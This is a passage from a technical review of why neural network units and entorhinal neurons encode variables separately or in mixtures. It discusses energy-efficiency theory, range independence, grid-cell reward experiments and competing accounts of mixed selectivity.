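The researchers then cubed every input and left the targets unchanged. The early layers now mixed the sources, while the later layers separated them. Mixed units in the early layers are compatible with the energy argument, because the network has to undo the cubing before it can undo the rotation. Each input was a weighted sum of all six sources before it was cubed, so a unit that helps to undo the cubing of one input depends on all six.

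The last hidden layer is closest to the theorem's setting, because the network's output is a weighted sum of that layer's units. For the other layers there is only a conjecture that the penalties make each layer as linear in the sources and as modular as the computation allows. The sources were independent throughout, so the experiment does not show whether range or independence matters.

### Cutting corners from the what-where task

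Dorrell and colleagues changed the training data in three ways to separate the effects of range and independence. They removed combinations of source values at a corner, removed combinations from the centre or the diagonals, or added correlation while keeping every combination. They then compared the networks at equal normalised multi-information using CInfoM, the modularity score that conditions on the other sources.

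In the what-where task, the input is an image of 9 by 9 pixels, divided into nine 3 by 3 regions, with one pixel lit. The network reports which region contains the lit pixel ("where") and which of the nine positions in that region it occupies ("what"), each as a number from 1 to 9. It has one hidden layer of 25 ReLU units. Each pixel has its own weights to these units, so the network can give each of the 81 combinations almost any pattern of activity, and its design does not force the code to be linear.

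When all 81 combinations were equally common, the hidden layer split into "what" units and "where" units. Networks without the ReLU and the energy penalties mixed the two. The split also appeared with letter-like shapes instead of single pixels, and when the network had a separate output for each answer instead of giving the answer as a number.

The three changes had different effects:

- **Corner removed.** Removing a single combination from one corner left the code modular. Removing more produced mixed units, and the score fell steeply as the gap grew.
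- **Diagonals removed.** The researchers removed combinations along both diagonals, starting in the middle. Even when both diagonals were gone, which removes one combination from each corner, the units did not mix.
- **Correlation added.** Repeating the combinations on a diagonal correlates the sources without removing anything. It lowered the score less than a corner cut that created the same mutual information.

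The paper gives the scores only as curves with standard error bands. Each experiment used five random seeds, and all the networks solved the task with negligible error.

For the first result, the ellipse test predicts that with 81 equally common combinations on a grid, the best linear code stays modular when a triangle of one, three or six combinations is missing from a corner, and mixes when the triangle has ten. The trained networks mixed as soon as more than one combination was missing, probably because a ReLU unit can stay at zero over part of the grid and so respond to both sources with a smaller bias than a linear unit needs. The test correctly predicts the results of the other two changes, where the code stays modular with both diagonals missing and with any correlation that keeps all the corners.

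### Autoencoders and latent quantisation

The second task is further from the theorem's assumptions because its readout is also nonlinear. Dorrell and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on three sources with 21 possible values each. The encoder and decoder were small ReLU networks with a six-unit code between them. Independent sources gave modular codes. Removing the corners of the data made units mix sources far more than removing central data or adding correlation while keeping the corners.

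The third task uses images and a different constraint, latent quantisation, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each unit of an autoencoder's code can take only a few values, and training penalises the weights heavily. Suppose two sources have ten values each and each unit is also limited to ten. A modular code, with one source per unit, fits exactly. A code that stores the sum of the sources in one unit and their difference in the other would need 19 values per unit. A scrambled code, which assigns the 100 pairs of unit values to the 100 source combinations at random, would fit, but the decoder would need a complicated rule to read it, which the weight penalty presumably discourages.

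Dorrell and colleagues see quantisation as the machine-learning analogue of the biological constraints. Like nonnegativity, it makes the unit axes special, and like an activity penalty, it limits how much of the available space the code can use.

They trained this autoencoder on Isaac3D, a set of naturalistic images with nine known factors. They held three factors fixed and varied the other six, which gave 12,288 images. The autoencoder had twelve units, each with ten possible values. Again, removing corners did more damage than the other two changes. The autoencoder uses quantisation in place of nonnegativity and the activity penalty, so the experiment does not test the theorem directly, but it suggests that extreme combinations matter under more than one cost function.

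### Networks that produce two oscillations

Without input, a linear recurrent network's activity can only grow, decay or oscillate steadily. Dorrell and colleagues therefore studied linear networks that must output two cosine waves of different frequencies, with nonnegative activity and energy penalties. The two waves are the sources, and the data contain only the combinations of values that the waves take together over time.

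If the ratio of two waves' frequencies is irrational, the pair never repeats and comes arbitrarily close to every combination of their values. The waves are then range independent, and the best code is modular.

If one frequency is a whole-number multiple of the other, the best code mixes them. For example, when the fast wave has twice the frequency of the slow one, it peaks every time the slow wave is at its lowest point, so the two are never at their lowest together. A unit that computes $\cos t + \tfrac14\cos 2t$ never falls below −0.75, so it needs a bias of 0.75, compared with 1 for the slow wave alone. Its mean squared activity is 1.09, compared with a total of 1.59 for two separate units.

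This works for any whole-number ratio, because the fast wave is then at the same point of its cycle at every trough of the slow one. The mixed unit only needs the sign that puts a peak of the fast wave there. (The proof in the paper's appendix uses the wrong sign when the multiple is even and an unhelpful phase when it is odd, but the conclusion is correct.)

Other rational ratios, such as 3 to 2, give modular codes. At that ratio, the fast wave completes one and a half cycles between successive troughs of the slow wave. If it peaks at one trough, it is at a low point at the next, and the bias must be large enough to offset that low point. The waves trace a sparse repeating curve, but the curve passes close enough to the corners to make mixing inefficient. Dorrell and colleagues prove this only for one alignment of the two waves, and the proof has a gap for ratios such as 3 to 2. For the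 remaining cases they rely on numerical checks.

The analysis also assumes a task of unlimited length and a penalty on the recurrent weights large enough to keep extra frequencies out of the network. In a task of limited length, a ratio close enough to a whole number has the same effect as a whole number, because the waves don't have time to drift apart.

The researchers trained linear networks of 16 units on ten pairs of frequencies and measured how much of each unit's activity lay at each frequency. Units carried one frequency when the ratio of the fast frequency to the slow one was irrational or a fraction, and both when it was a whole number. The only whole-number ratio they tested was two.

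### Beats, and a network that copies another network

In the next test, a ReLU network of 16 units received pulses at two frequencies and had to output two cosine waves, one at the difference of the frequencies and one at their sum. Since $\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$, the task requires multiplying signals, which a linear network cannot do.

As in the linear networks, the units mixed the two outputs when the ratio between the output frequencies was a whole number and separated them otherwise. The input frequencies can have a whole-number ratio when the output frequencies don't. For example, pulses at frequencies 4 and 1 require outputs at 3 and 5, so the theory predicts a modular code.

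Pure waves are an unusual kind of data, so Dorrell and colleagues also trained "student" networks to reproduce the outputs of randomly generated "teacher" networks. Each teacher had two tanh hidden units, which were the sources. The student had 64 ReLU units and was trained only on the teacher's inputs and outputs, not its hidden activity.

To control how the sources occurred together, the researchers drew target hidden activity from a chosen distribution, then solved for the input that would drive the teacher to that activity at the next step. Across a batch of sequences, they matched each teacher state to a nearby target to keep the inputs small and make the teacher's activity depend as much as possible on its own dynamics.

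The student networks stayed modular when the sources became more dependent but their joint distribution kept its corners, and became mixed when the corners disappeared. In a third condition, the corners became sparse without disappearing, and the networks also became mixed, though more slowly. The exact theorem predicts no mixing in that condition, but the result is consistent with networks that tolerate some error at rare points.

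### How the choice of penalties affects the result

A network's tolerance for errors depends on how heavily training weights errors against energy, and this weighting varied considerably across Dorrell and colleagues' experiments.

| Experiment | Hidden or code units | Weight on error | Weight on activity energy | Weight on weight energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What-where | 25 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
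| Autoencoder of three sources | 6 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Two waves, linear network | 16 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Beats, ReLU network | 16 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Teacher and student | 64 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Errors count 100 times as much as activity energy in the first two experiments, 10 times as much in the last two, and twice as much for the linear waves. The tasks differ in scale, so these ratios are not strictly comparable. Other things being equal, though, the student network would ignore corners about ten times as common as those the what-where network would ignore. The researchers chose these values and adjusted some training settings between experiments, so the corner frequency at which modularity falls cannot be treated as a general threshold.

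The graded curves are therefore expected, even though the theorem gives a yes-or-no answer. A network trained for a limited time with finite penalties only approaches the best code, and the best code itself can mix variables to different degrees. The experiments support the conclusion that missing corners do more harm than correlation that keeps them. They don't give a rule for how much mixing a given dataset will cause in a larger network, or show what happens without an activity penalty, which ordinary training does not include.

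### Noise as a reason for modular networks

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, get modular networks from a different form of regularisation. A real neuron's firing varies more when it fires faster, roughly as in a Poisson process, where the variance equals the mean. The researchers added noise to each unit with variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$, where $h$ is the unit's activity. Noise with constant variance has $\alpha = 0$, Poisson-like noise has $\alpha = 1$, and noise whose typical size is proportional to activity has $\alpha = 2$.

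The network had three hidden layers of 32 units and had to compute four unrelated nonlinear functions, one for each of its four independent inputs. The researchers grouped the units in each layer by the similarity of their incoming weights. The units fell into four separate groups with $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, but not with constant noise. More noise made the groups clearer but also raised the network's error.

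The effect of the noise on the output explains the result. If unit $j$ has outgoing weights $W_{ij}$, its noise adds an expected squared error proportional to $\sum_i W_{ij}^2|h_j|^\alpha$. Qian and colleagues turned this into a penalty that needs no noise:

$$L_{\text{WA}} = \sum_j \Big(\sum_i W_{ij}^2\Big)\,|h_j|^\alpha ,$$

summed over all layers, with $\alpha = 2$ in most of their experiments. It also produced four groups.

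The energy theory adds activity and weight terms, whereas this penalty multiplies them. Halving a unit's activity and doubling its outgoing weights leaves the product unchanged for $\alpha = 2$, so the network cannot lower the penalty this way and needs no separate weight penalty. A unit without outgoing weights incurs no penalty. In the reported comparison, an ordinary activity penalty also gave modular networks but left some units permanently silent. A weight penalty alone did not separate the functions.

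Splitting a unit into four copies at half strength leaves the additive cost unchanged but cuts the multiplied cost to a quarter, because independent noise in the copies partly averages out. Spreading each function over many units therefore lowers the noise-based cost but makes no difference in the energy theory.

Tests with other activation functions showed that positive activity alone was not enough to make networks as modular as those with ReLU units. The main networks used a leaky ReLU, which passes on a tenth of any negative input, so their activity could fall slightly below zero. Networks with sigmoid units, whose output is always positive, were less modular than ReLU networks under the same penalty, though slightly more modular than tanh networks. Qian and colleagues attribute the lower modularity of sigmoid and tanh networks to saturation, in which a unit's output levels off for large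 inputs and so weakens the penalty's effect.

In two further experiments, similar to the one with cubed inputs, the network mixed variables only where the task required it. When the task was to rotate two of the inputs into each other before applying the functions, the first layer had three groups, one of which handled both rotated inputs, and the later layers had four. When the rotation came after the functions, the hidden layers had four groups and only the last set of weights mixed them.

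The amount of data needed to find the modular solution grew exponentially with the number of inputs. According to the researchers, this is because data points can reveal that an output doesn't depend on an input only if they are close enough together to give the local slope in every direction, and the number of points needed to fill a space that densely multiplies with each added dimension.

These modularity tests used only independent, uniform inputs. They show that another penalty can favour modular networks, but not whether that penalty is sensitive to missing corners in the input distribution. Training the same networks on inputs with a corner removed, and on correlated inputs with all corners present, would test this.

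## Do grid cells and other entorhinal cells fit the theory?

In the networks described so far, a researcher chose the sources. Nobody chooses the sources for a rat's entorhinal cortex, but an experimenter chooses where the rat finds food, and so which combinations of position and reward it encounters. The theory can therefore make predictions about real cells.

Grid cells come in groups called modules. Cells in the same module fire on the same hexagonal lattice, each with its own shift, and different modules have different lattices. An object-vector cell fires when the animal is at a particular distance and direction from an object, wherever the object is in the room. The two populations barely overlap, as if position in the room and position relative to objects were two sources in a modular code.

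### A model with movable and fixed objects

Whittington and colleagues modelled this separation with artificial worlds of 16 by 16 locations, each containing up to eight objects. For every location, a linear readout of the units' activity had to report which location it was, whether it held an object, and which moves led towards the nearest object. The researchers applied the usual nonnegativity and energy penalties and added one more requirement,

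$$z(x) = f(W_a\, z(x-a)),$$

where $z(x)$ is the activity at location $x$, $a$ is a step in one of four directions, $W_a$ is a weight matrix for that step, and $f$ is the activation function. A network that satisfies this equation can keep track of its position from its own movements, which neuroscientists call path integration.

In one version, the objects moved from world to world, so location alone gave no information about where they were. The units then formed two groups. One group had grid-like maps that stayed the same however the objects were arranged. Units in the other group had maps that re-centred on the objects, and they went silent when there were none. Without the ReLU there was only one group, and its units fired in several shapeless patches.

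In the other version, the network was trained on a single world, so location determined everything about the objects. The grid-like patterns warped, and their firing fields lined up with the objects.

The model explains why the two cell types are separate, but Whittington and colleagues note that it doesn't explain why each looks as it does. They suggest that the warping explains a conflict between two recording studies published together in 2019.

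### Two experiments with rewards

Boccara, Nardin and colleagues (2019), in *The Entorhinal Cognitive Map is Attracted to Goals*, trained four rats to find food hidden in three of the 177 wells of a circular maze 120 cm across. The researchers picked new wells at random each day and gave the rats about 40 trials to learn them. Before and after learning, the rats explored the maze for 15 to 20 minutes with no food in it, and the researchers compared the grid maps from the two sessions.

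Of the 56 grid cells, 89% had at least one firing field that moved significantly towards a goal. Rats spend more time near goals after learning, which could distort a map by itself, so the researchers ran two controls. They equalised the time spent in each part of the maze, and they simulated each cell's firing from a model fitted before learning and driven by the rat's behaviour afterwards. The effect remained after both controls. There was little detectable attraction beyond about 30 cm from a goal, and the fields still clustered around the old goals the next day.

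Butler, Hardcastle and Giocomo (2019), in *Remembered Reward Locations Restructure Entorhinal Spatial Maps*, recorded the same rats foraging freely for randomly placed rewards and returning to a remembered reward location. According to their abstract, the maps restructured to incorporate the reward location, and position became easier to decode near it. Spatially tuned cells also fired more near the reward. Dorrell and colleagues slightly oversimplify this result when they summarise it as grids that rotated but kept a purely spatial code. Boccara and colleagues, unlike Butler and colleagues, emphasise individual fields drawn towards goals, but reward changed the map in both studies.

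### Why independence cannot explain the difference

Whittington and colleagues attributed the warping to behaviour. Boccara's rats ran stereotyped routes between rewards, so space and behaviour were not independent. But space and behaviour weren't independent for Butler's rats either, because some places were much more likely to hold a reward than others. A theory that requires independence predicts mixing in both experiments.

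Dorrell and colleagues point out that Butler's and Boccara's experiments differ in range independence. Butler's rats foraged freely for rewards all over the floor, so every combination of position and reward could occur. For Boccara's rats, most combinations were impossible on any one day.

They tested this reasoning with a linear recurrent network in rooms of nine squares, the same set-up as in their three-object task. This time the network had to report the agent's position and the displacement of a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in the others it was in one of two fixed places. They varied the share of rooms with fixed reward places and looked at how the units divided the two variables.

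Separate units encoded position and reward until every room had fixed rewards, after which the units mixed the two. The table shows why this pattern favours range over independence as the explanation, assuming that the agent spends equal time in every square.

| Share of rooms with fixed rewards | Combinations of position and displacement that occur | Multi-information (bits) | Best code |
|---|---|---|---|
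| 0% | 81 of 81 | 0 | Separate units |
| 50% | 81 of 81 | 0.50 | Separate units |
| 90% | 81 of 81 | 1.64 | Separate units |
| 99% | 81 of 81 | 2.09 | Separate units |
| 100% | 18 of 81 | 2.17 | Mixed units |

Dependence grows steadily as fixed rooms become more common and barely increases at the last step, but the set of combinations that occur changes only at that step. The exact test for mixing covers only one-dimensional sources, so the last row relies on the simulation. A network that tolerates some error might start to mix earlier, because at 99% the 63 combinations that need a random room make up less than 1% of the data.

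### Which experiences count as the data?

The rewards in Boccara's experiment stayed in place within a day but moved around the maze over many days. They were then much like the movable objects in Whittington and colleagues' model, which left the grids undistorted. Dorrell and colleagues therefore have to treat a single day as the dataset for their theory to predict warping.

The fields moved within one day's trials, so the entorhinal code does change that fast, which gives this some support. But three of Boccara's four rats also spent 15 to 20 minutes each day foraging for scattered food crumbs in a familiar open arena. If the brain pooled that session with the maze, rewards could appear almost anywhere and the grids should not have moved. The explanation works only if the free foraging of Butler's rats counts towards the data and that of Boccara's rats does not. Perhaps a rat treats the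 open arena as a separate context, but the theory has no rule for this, so it could fit either result.

It is also not clear that a warped grid is a mixture in the theory's sense. A linear unit that mixes position with displacement from a reward adds a bump near the goal to a grid pattern. The bump shifts the peak of a nearby grid field toward the goal and leaves distant fields in place, which fits the 30 cm limit. But it should also raise the firing rate of the attracted fields. Boccara and colleagues found only a weak rise in peak rates after learning, and it was related neither to the goals nor to how strongly a field was attracted. The fields look as if they moved without gaining extra activity, so a nonlinear process is probably involved.

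### Why grid modules keep their own cells

The question of when cells mix variables also applies to grid modules, which all encode position. The simplest hexagonal pattern is a sum of three waves across the floor, with equal wavelengths and directions 60° apart. A grid cell combines the three waves of its own module but does not mix in waves from other modules.

Dorrell and colleagues found that units in oscillating networks mix two waves when one frequency is a whole-number multiple of the other, and they use this rule to explain why grid cell modules are separate. In an earlier theory of grid cells with the same nonnegativity and energy constraints, the best code uses frequencies that are not whole-number multiples of each other, so the rule predicts that units will not mix them.

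For example, if two waves with wavelengths of 40 and 56 cm both peak at the same point on a line, both are at their lowest 140 cm from that point, so a unit that adds them needs a bias of 2. Its mean squared activity is 5, compared with a total of 3 for two separate units. With wavelengths of 40 and 80 cm, where one is a whole-number multiple of the other, the mixed unit needs a bias of about 1.13 and has a mean squared activity of 2.27.

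The same arithmetic suggests why a cell combines the three waves of one module. Wherever two of them are at their lowest, the third is at its highest, and their sum never falls below −1.5. A unit that mixes all three has a hexagonal pattern and uses less energy, with a mean squared activity of 3.75 compared with a total of 4.5 for three single-wave units.

This example also shows a gap in the argument about modules. Any two of the three waves are range independent on a floor, but the best code still mixes all three. Dorrell and colleagues illustrate the separation of modules by plotting the strongest wave of one against the strongest wave of another, but two modules have six waves between them, and one pair is not enough to show how all six would be coded. The argument also requires a large enough space. In a laboratory box one metre wide, two waves may never reach their lowest points together,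 so the modules would have to separate because a rat's brain has evolved or learned to represent larger spaces.

*Functional independence of entorhinal grid cell modules enables remapping* describes recordings with many electrodes in several areas, which suggest that grid cell modules operate independently of one another. Separate codes would allow this, but other theories of grid cells allow it too.

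### Explanations that came after the data

Both accounts of warping were written after the 2019 recordings, and the second replaced the first because the first did not fit one of the two experiments. Dorrell and colleagues say that their theory now covers all known results on grid cell modularity. The two experiments are a weak test of the theory because they used different mazes, training and analyses, and any of these differences might explain why only one group saw fields move towards goals.

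Overlap between the sources is another possible explanation. *Convex Efficient Coding* showed that overlap can switch the best code from separate to mixed units or back. Nobody has measured how much position and reward overlap in the input to the entorhinal cortex, so one could always attribute a failed prediction about range to overlap.

Boccara interprets her result as an effect of memory. In Nautilus' *Goals and Rewards Redraw the Brain's Map of the World*, she says that grid cells carry information about goals as well as space. On this view, a grid warps because the place matters to the animal, and the warping should not depend on whether rewards sometimes appear elsewhere. Firing at the goals increased more in sessions where the rats remembered them better, which offers some support for her view.

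Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued in 2022 that path-integrating networks produce grid-like units only under particular modelling choices, so grid cells in a trained network are poor evidence that the brain solves the same problem. Their argument is relevant to Whittington and colleagues' model, which combines several penalties with hand-chosen weights, including 40 for path integration and 0.001 for activity energy.

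The absence of grid cells matters less for the claim about separation. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network on position and reward in a room of nine squares, which is too small for a hexagonal lattice, and the network still separates or mixes the variables as predicted. However, a model without grid cells cannot show how a grid warps.

### Cells that are mixed for another reason

More than a third of the entorhinal neurons that Hardcastle and colleagues recorded counted as mixed, but an unrecorded variable can make a pure cell look mixed. One such variable is the location that the population represents. Aery Jones, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *Entorhinal cortex represents task-relevant remote locations independently of CA1* that when mice stood still, the entorhinal population often represented places far from the animal. An analysis that assumed the code always referred to the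 animal's actual location would mislabel that activity.

This kind of doubt does not apply to some mixed cells. Dorrell and colleagues cite Vollan and colleagues (2025) as clear evidence that cells tuned to both position and velocity update the represented position during path integration. To move that position north, the network has to pass activity from cells for one place to cells for the place just north of it, and only when the animal is heading north. A cell that responds to place and heading together can do this through ordinary fixed connections, but a cell that responds to place alone cannot.

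Position and heading occur in nearly every combination when an animal forages freely, so by the energy argument alone, separate cells should encode them. The models described here don't produce cells that mix the two because they don't need them. Each model has a separate weight matrix for every movement, and choosing the matrix serves the same function as the mixed cells in the brain. The separation in these models therefore applies only to variables the network has to report, and is little evidence about variables it must multiply together.

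### Recordings since 2019

More recent experiments have moved or withheld rewards, but their aim was not to test range independence. Their results are mixed for the theory.

Two of them show some separation. Issa, Radvansky and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral entorhinal cortex subpopulations represent experiential epochs surrounding reward*, imaged a neighbouring region in mice and found one population of cells for approaching a goal, another for leaving it and a third for consuming the reward. When the reward moved, all three shifted with it at once. These phases happen one at a time, so they behave like categories, for which the theory also predicts separate units. *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* reports that after a reward moved along a track, about 21% of place cells in the hippocampus kept their place on the track, while others changed with the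 reward. The hippocampus receives entorhinal input but may mix variables for other reasons, so this is only indirect evidence.

The results in *Parahippocampal neurons encode task-relevant information for goal-directed navigation* are harder to reconcile with the theory. The researchers compared journeys home from a goal after rewarded correct choices and after unrewarded wrong ones. Both outcomes occurred, so position on the way home and trial outcome should be close to range independent, and a modular code would keep them in different cells. Yet between 60% and 73% of the 565 units, depending on the part of the maze, fired more after unrewarded trials, and spatial maps changed as well. A general change in the animal's state after a missed reward could explain the higher firing rates, but it would not obviously explain the changes in the maps.

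Another difficulty for the theory is that the code may not settle on a single optimum. *Task-anchored grid cell firing is selectively associated with successful path integration-dependent behaviour* (Clark and Nolan, 2024) reports that grid cells in mice sometimes fired at fixed places in the task and sometimes tracked distance travelled, switching between the two within a session. The statistics of the task had not changed, so a theory that assigns one best code to each dataset cannot explain the switch. Similarly, Boccara and colleagues found that during learning, activity flickered between the old map and the new one without passing through intermediate maps.

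### An experiment that would test the prediction

A direct test could keep Boccara's maze, with its hidden wells and unrewarded sessions before and after learning, and vary only the extra trials. All rats would learn three fixed wells a day with the same number of trials. One group would get no extra trials. A second would get extra trials with food in random wells anywhere in the maze. A third would get as many extra trials as the second, but with the random wells confined to one half of the maze. The experimenter would adjust how often each well held food so that the statistical dependence between position and reward was the same in the second and third groups.

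The theory predicts that grids will warp in the other two groups but not in the second. If warping instead reflects how much a remembered place matters, grids in all three groups should warp about equally, provided the rats remember the fixed wells equally well. The time they spend at those wells in the second unrewarded session would show whether they do.

Boccara and colleagues' measure of attraction would serve as the outcome. For a field whose distance from a goal is $d_{\text{pre}}$ before learning and $d_{\text{post}}$ afterwards, it is

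$$\frac{d_{\text{pre}}-d_{\text{post}}}{d_{\text{pre}}+d_{\text{post}}}\,\lvert\cos\theta\rvert ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the field's movement and the direction of the goal. A field that starts 20 cm from a goal and moves 10 cm straight towards it scores 0.33.

A fourth group of rats could show which experiences the brain pools. They would get the random trials on the previous day or in a different arena. If their grids warped and the second group's did not, the relevant dataset would be the current day's experience on the current maze, as the explanation of Boccara's result requires. The experimenter would also need to vary the share of random trials, because an animal that tolerates some error may ignore rare ones. Nobody knows how rare a combination must be before the entorhinal cortex stops accounting for it.

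## For what other reasons do units mix variables?

Missing corners don't explain every mixed unit, as the entorhinal cells that combine place and heading show. Other explanations of mixing reach well beyond the entorhinal cortex: mixed units may make a readout possible, protect a code against noise, or be quicker to learn. (A network may also mix variables because it has too few units, and a pure unit can look mixed if nobody recorded its variable.)

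### Mixing that makes a readout possible

Dorrell and colleagues call flexible nonlinear classification the predominant theory of mixed selectivity. Rigotti and colleagues argued for it in 2013 using recordings from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports planning and rule-following. In a simple model, a downstream neuron compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, so the code has to represent information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

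The simplest such function is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Let $p$ and $r$ each be −1 or 1, and suppose that a downstream neuron must respond only to a large reward at the start or a small reward at the far end. For any readout $uA + vB + c$, the outputs for these two stops add up to $2u + 2v + 2c$. The outputs for the other two stops have the same sum, so the readout can't be high for one pair and low for the other. $C$ and $D$ fail in the same way, because a weighted sum of them is still a weighted sum of $p$ and $r$. Adding the nonlinear mixed unit $M = \max(0,\, p + r - 1)$ solves the problem.

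| Position | Reward | $A$ | $B$ | $M$ | $A + B - 4M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Small | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start | Large | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Far end | Small | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Far end | Large | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

No collection of single-source units can replace $M$, however nonlinear they are. A linear readout of such units is a function of $p$ plus a function of $r$, so the same cancellation applies.

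Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two kinds of memory test made 24 conditions, which can be divided into two classes in about 17 million ways. The researchers estimated how many of these divisions a linear classifier could make from the neurons' activity. After the second object, the estimate reached the maximum, equivalent to 24 dimensions. This required enlarging the population with artificial neurons, made by relabelling the objects in real responses. Simulated neurons that each responded to one variable, with matching noise, stayed below 8 dimensions.

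When the monkeys recalled the objects wrongly, the dimensionality of the neural activity fell, yet a decoder could still recover both objects from it. The fall remained after the researchers subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response but disappeared when they subtracted the nonlinear part. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the monkeys relied on the mixed neurons. Strong nonlinear mixing is also not a universal finding, since *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited amounts in either area.

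### Exclusive-or creates missing corners

The readout account is about what a finished code must be able to do, and it applies even to independent sources if the task needs a nonlinear function of them. The energy theory can also describe this case. The exclusive-or answer is $q = -pr$, which is 1 when the two sources disagree and −1 when they agree. If the readout must output $p$, $r$ and $q$, then $q$ is a third source, and the data contain four of the cube's eight corners. This is the earlier example of three coin flips with one sign reversed, and its best code is mixed.

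With only four data points, any pattern of activity is a weighted sum of $p$, $r$ and $q$ plus a constant, so the linear theory also covers nonlinear units here. Three single-source units, $p+1$, $r+1$ and $q+1$, have an activity energy of 6. The four units

$$\max(0,\,p+r),\quad \max(0,\,p-r),\quad \max(0,\,r-p),\quad \max(0,\,-p-r)$$

need the same total squared readout weight and have an activity energy of 4, which is the lowest possible for that weight. Each has activity 2 for one combination and is silent for the other three.

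When the task requires a nonlinear function, the readout account and the missing-corner account agree that units should mix. They differ when the task requires only $p$ and $r$. On that task, the modular code and these four units tie on activity energy (4) and squared readout weight (2), and the modular code is better only in its incoming weights (2 against 8). The tie depends on the sources having two values and the units being nonlinear, but it means that a small additional reason could lead a ReLU network to mix such sources.

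The energy calculation also predicts that mixed units should each fire for a single combination. The readout account is less specific, since any sufficiently varied set of nonlinear mixtures will do. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* found such single-combination neurons in mice navigating a maze. The mice had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one, and the direction of the reward was the exclusive-or of the two. Neurons in posterior cortex responded to single trial types, and a relatively small number of them represented the reward's direction accurately. Rigotti and colleagues searched the prefrontal recordings for cells that fire for just one condition and ruled them out as the source of the high dimensionality. Most neurons there helped represent many conditions, which favours the readout account over the energy calculation, at least in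 that area.

A linear mixture gives a linear readout nothing it could not already get from unmixed units, so finding one in a network with plenty of units would count against the readout account and for an energy-based one. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* states that recordings have shown linear mixing only marginally. Missing corners can also produce nonlinear mixtures in ReLU networks, so a nonlinear mixture alone doesn't show which account is right.

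### Mixing that protects against noise

Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, give a reason for mixing that applies even without a nonlinear task. They consider $K$ variables with $n$ values each. In a code of order $O$, each neuron fires for one combination of values of $O$ variables. A code of order 1 is a single-variable code, and a code of order $K$ has one neuron for each combination of values of all $K$ variables.

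Changing one variable changes which neurons are active. The more variables each neuron combines, the larger the share of the active neurons that changes. If $P$ is the activity energy and $\Delta$ the smallest distance between the activity patterns of two different stimuli, then

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{P} = \frac{2O}{K}.$$

At the same energy, a higher-order code therefore keeps its patterns further apart. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each neuron and a decoder that picks the most likely stimulus, the chance of an error is approximately

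$$N\,Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{P}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{O}{2K}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of patterns at the smallest distance and $Q(x)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $x$.

Suppose position and reward have two values each and $\sqrt P = 4\sigma$. The order-1 code has one neuron for each of the four values, and two of them fire at every stop. Its error rate is about $2\,Q(2)$, or 4.6%. The order-2 code has one neuron for each of the four combinations of position and reward. Only one fires at every stop, but it fires more strongly than either active neuron in the order-1 code, and the error rate is about $3\,Q(2.83)$, or 0.7%. At lower noise, the two error rates differ by several orders of magnitude.

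Like the energy theory, this claim is about the best code, but its prediction for independent sources is the opposite. In this framework every stimulus is equally easy to confuse with others, so the error rate doesn't depend on how often each combination occurs. Mixing doesn't require removing a corner, and restoring the corner shouldn't abolish mixing.

Codes in which each neuron combines more variables need more neurons. Three variables with ten values each take 30 neurons if each neuron responds to one variable, 300 if it combines two and 1,000 if it combines all three. Even after counting the energy needed to keep idle neurons alive, Johnston and colleagues find that, for $K$ variables with $n$ values each, some mixed code beats the single-variable code once the total energy exceeds $n^2K^2$. They predict that neurons will combine fewer variables where the brain needs finer distinctions.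 Decoding errors in a fully mixed code also land on random stimuli, which is bad for a quantity such as orientation, where a small error is better than a large one. Less mixed codes therefore have lower average squared error when the energy budget is small.

This seems to contradict the finding of Qian and colleagues that activity-dependent noise makes networks modular, but I think most of the conflict comes from a difference in readouts. In the two-valued example, the four single-combination units and the modular pair $A$ and $B$ have the same activity energy, and each code needs a squared weight of 1 to read out position. Noise passes through those weights, so a linear estimate of position is equally noisy with either code. Mixing helps only a decoder that uses the whole pattern to choose among combinations. Qian and colleagues trained networks to match numerical targets, each depending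 on a different input, so noise from units representing the other inputs could only make an output less accurate.

### Mixing that is quicker to learn

The explanations so far compare finished codes. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue instead that mixing can come from the path that training takes. Their ReLU network receives an object's identity and one of three contexts, and outputs the object's properties. Some properties apply in every context and others in only one. Every object appears in every context, so object and context are independent, but suppressing a property in the wrong context requires a nonlinear function of both. The training has no penalty on activity or weights.

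To track how the ReLU network learns, the researchers built a second network out of linear pathways that a fixed rule switches on or off for each data point. They looked for a rule that reproduced the ReLU network's loss throughout training. The matching network has four pathways. One is always on and learns the average response. Each of the other three is on in two of the three contexts, and together they learn what remains. All four feed every output, so each pathway makes errors that the others cancel. No hidden unit in the ReLU network serves only one context.

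The reason is speed. When the weights start out small, the strength $b$ of a pathway with one hidden layer grows at first roughly as

$$\tau \frac{db}{dt} = 2Sb,$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale and $S$ measures the correlation between the pathway's inputs and the desired outputs, counting zero for data on which the pathway is off. For a property that always has the same value, a pathway open in two contexts of three has twice the $S$ of a pathway open in one, and its strength grows at twice the rate. By the time a specialised pathway gets going, the shared ones have removed most of the error it could have learned from.

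Jarvis and colleagues argue that their switching pattern is the only one that matches the ReLU network's loss, and the fastest that such a network can implement. The last step of their proof uses simulation to compare the two remaining candidates. With four or five contexts, each context pathway was on in all contexts but one, so sharing increased. With a second hidden layer, the first layer became fully shared and the second kept the same kind of pathways, though individual runs varied.

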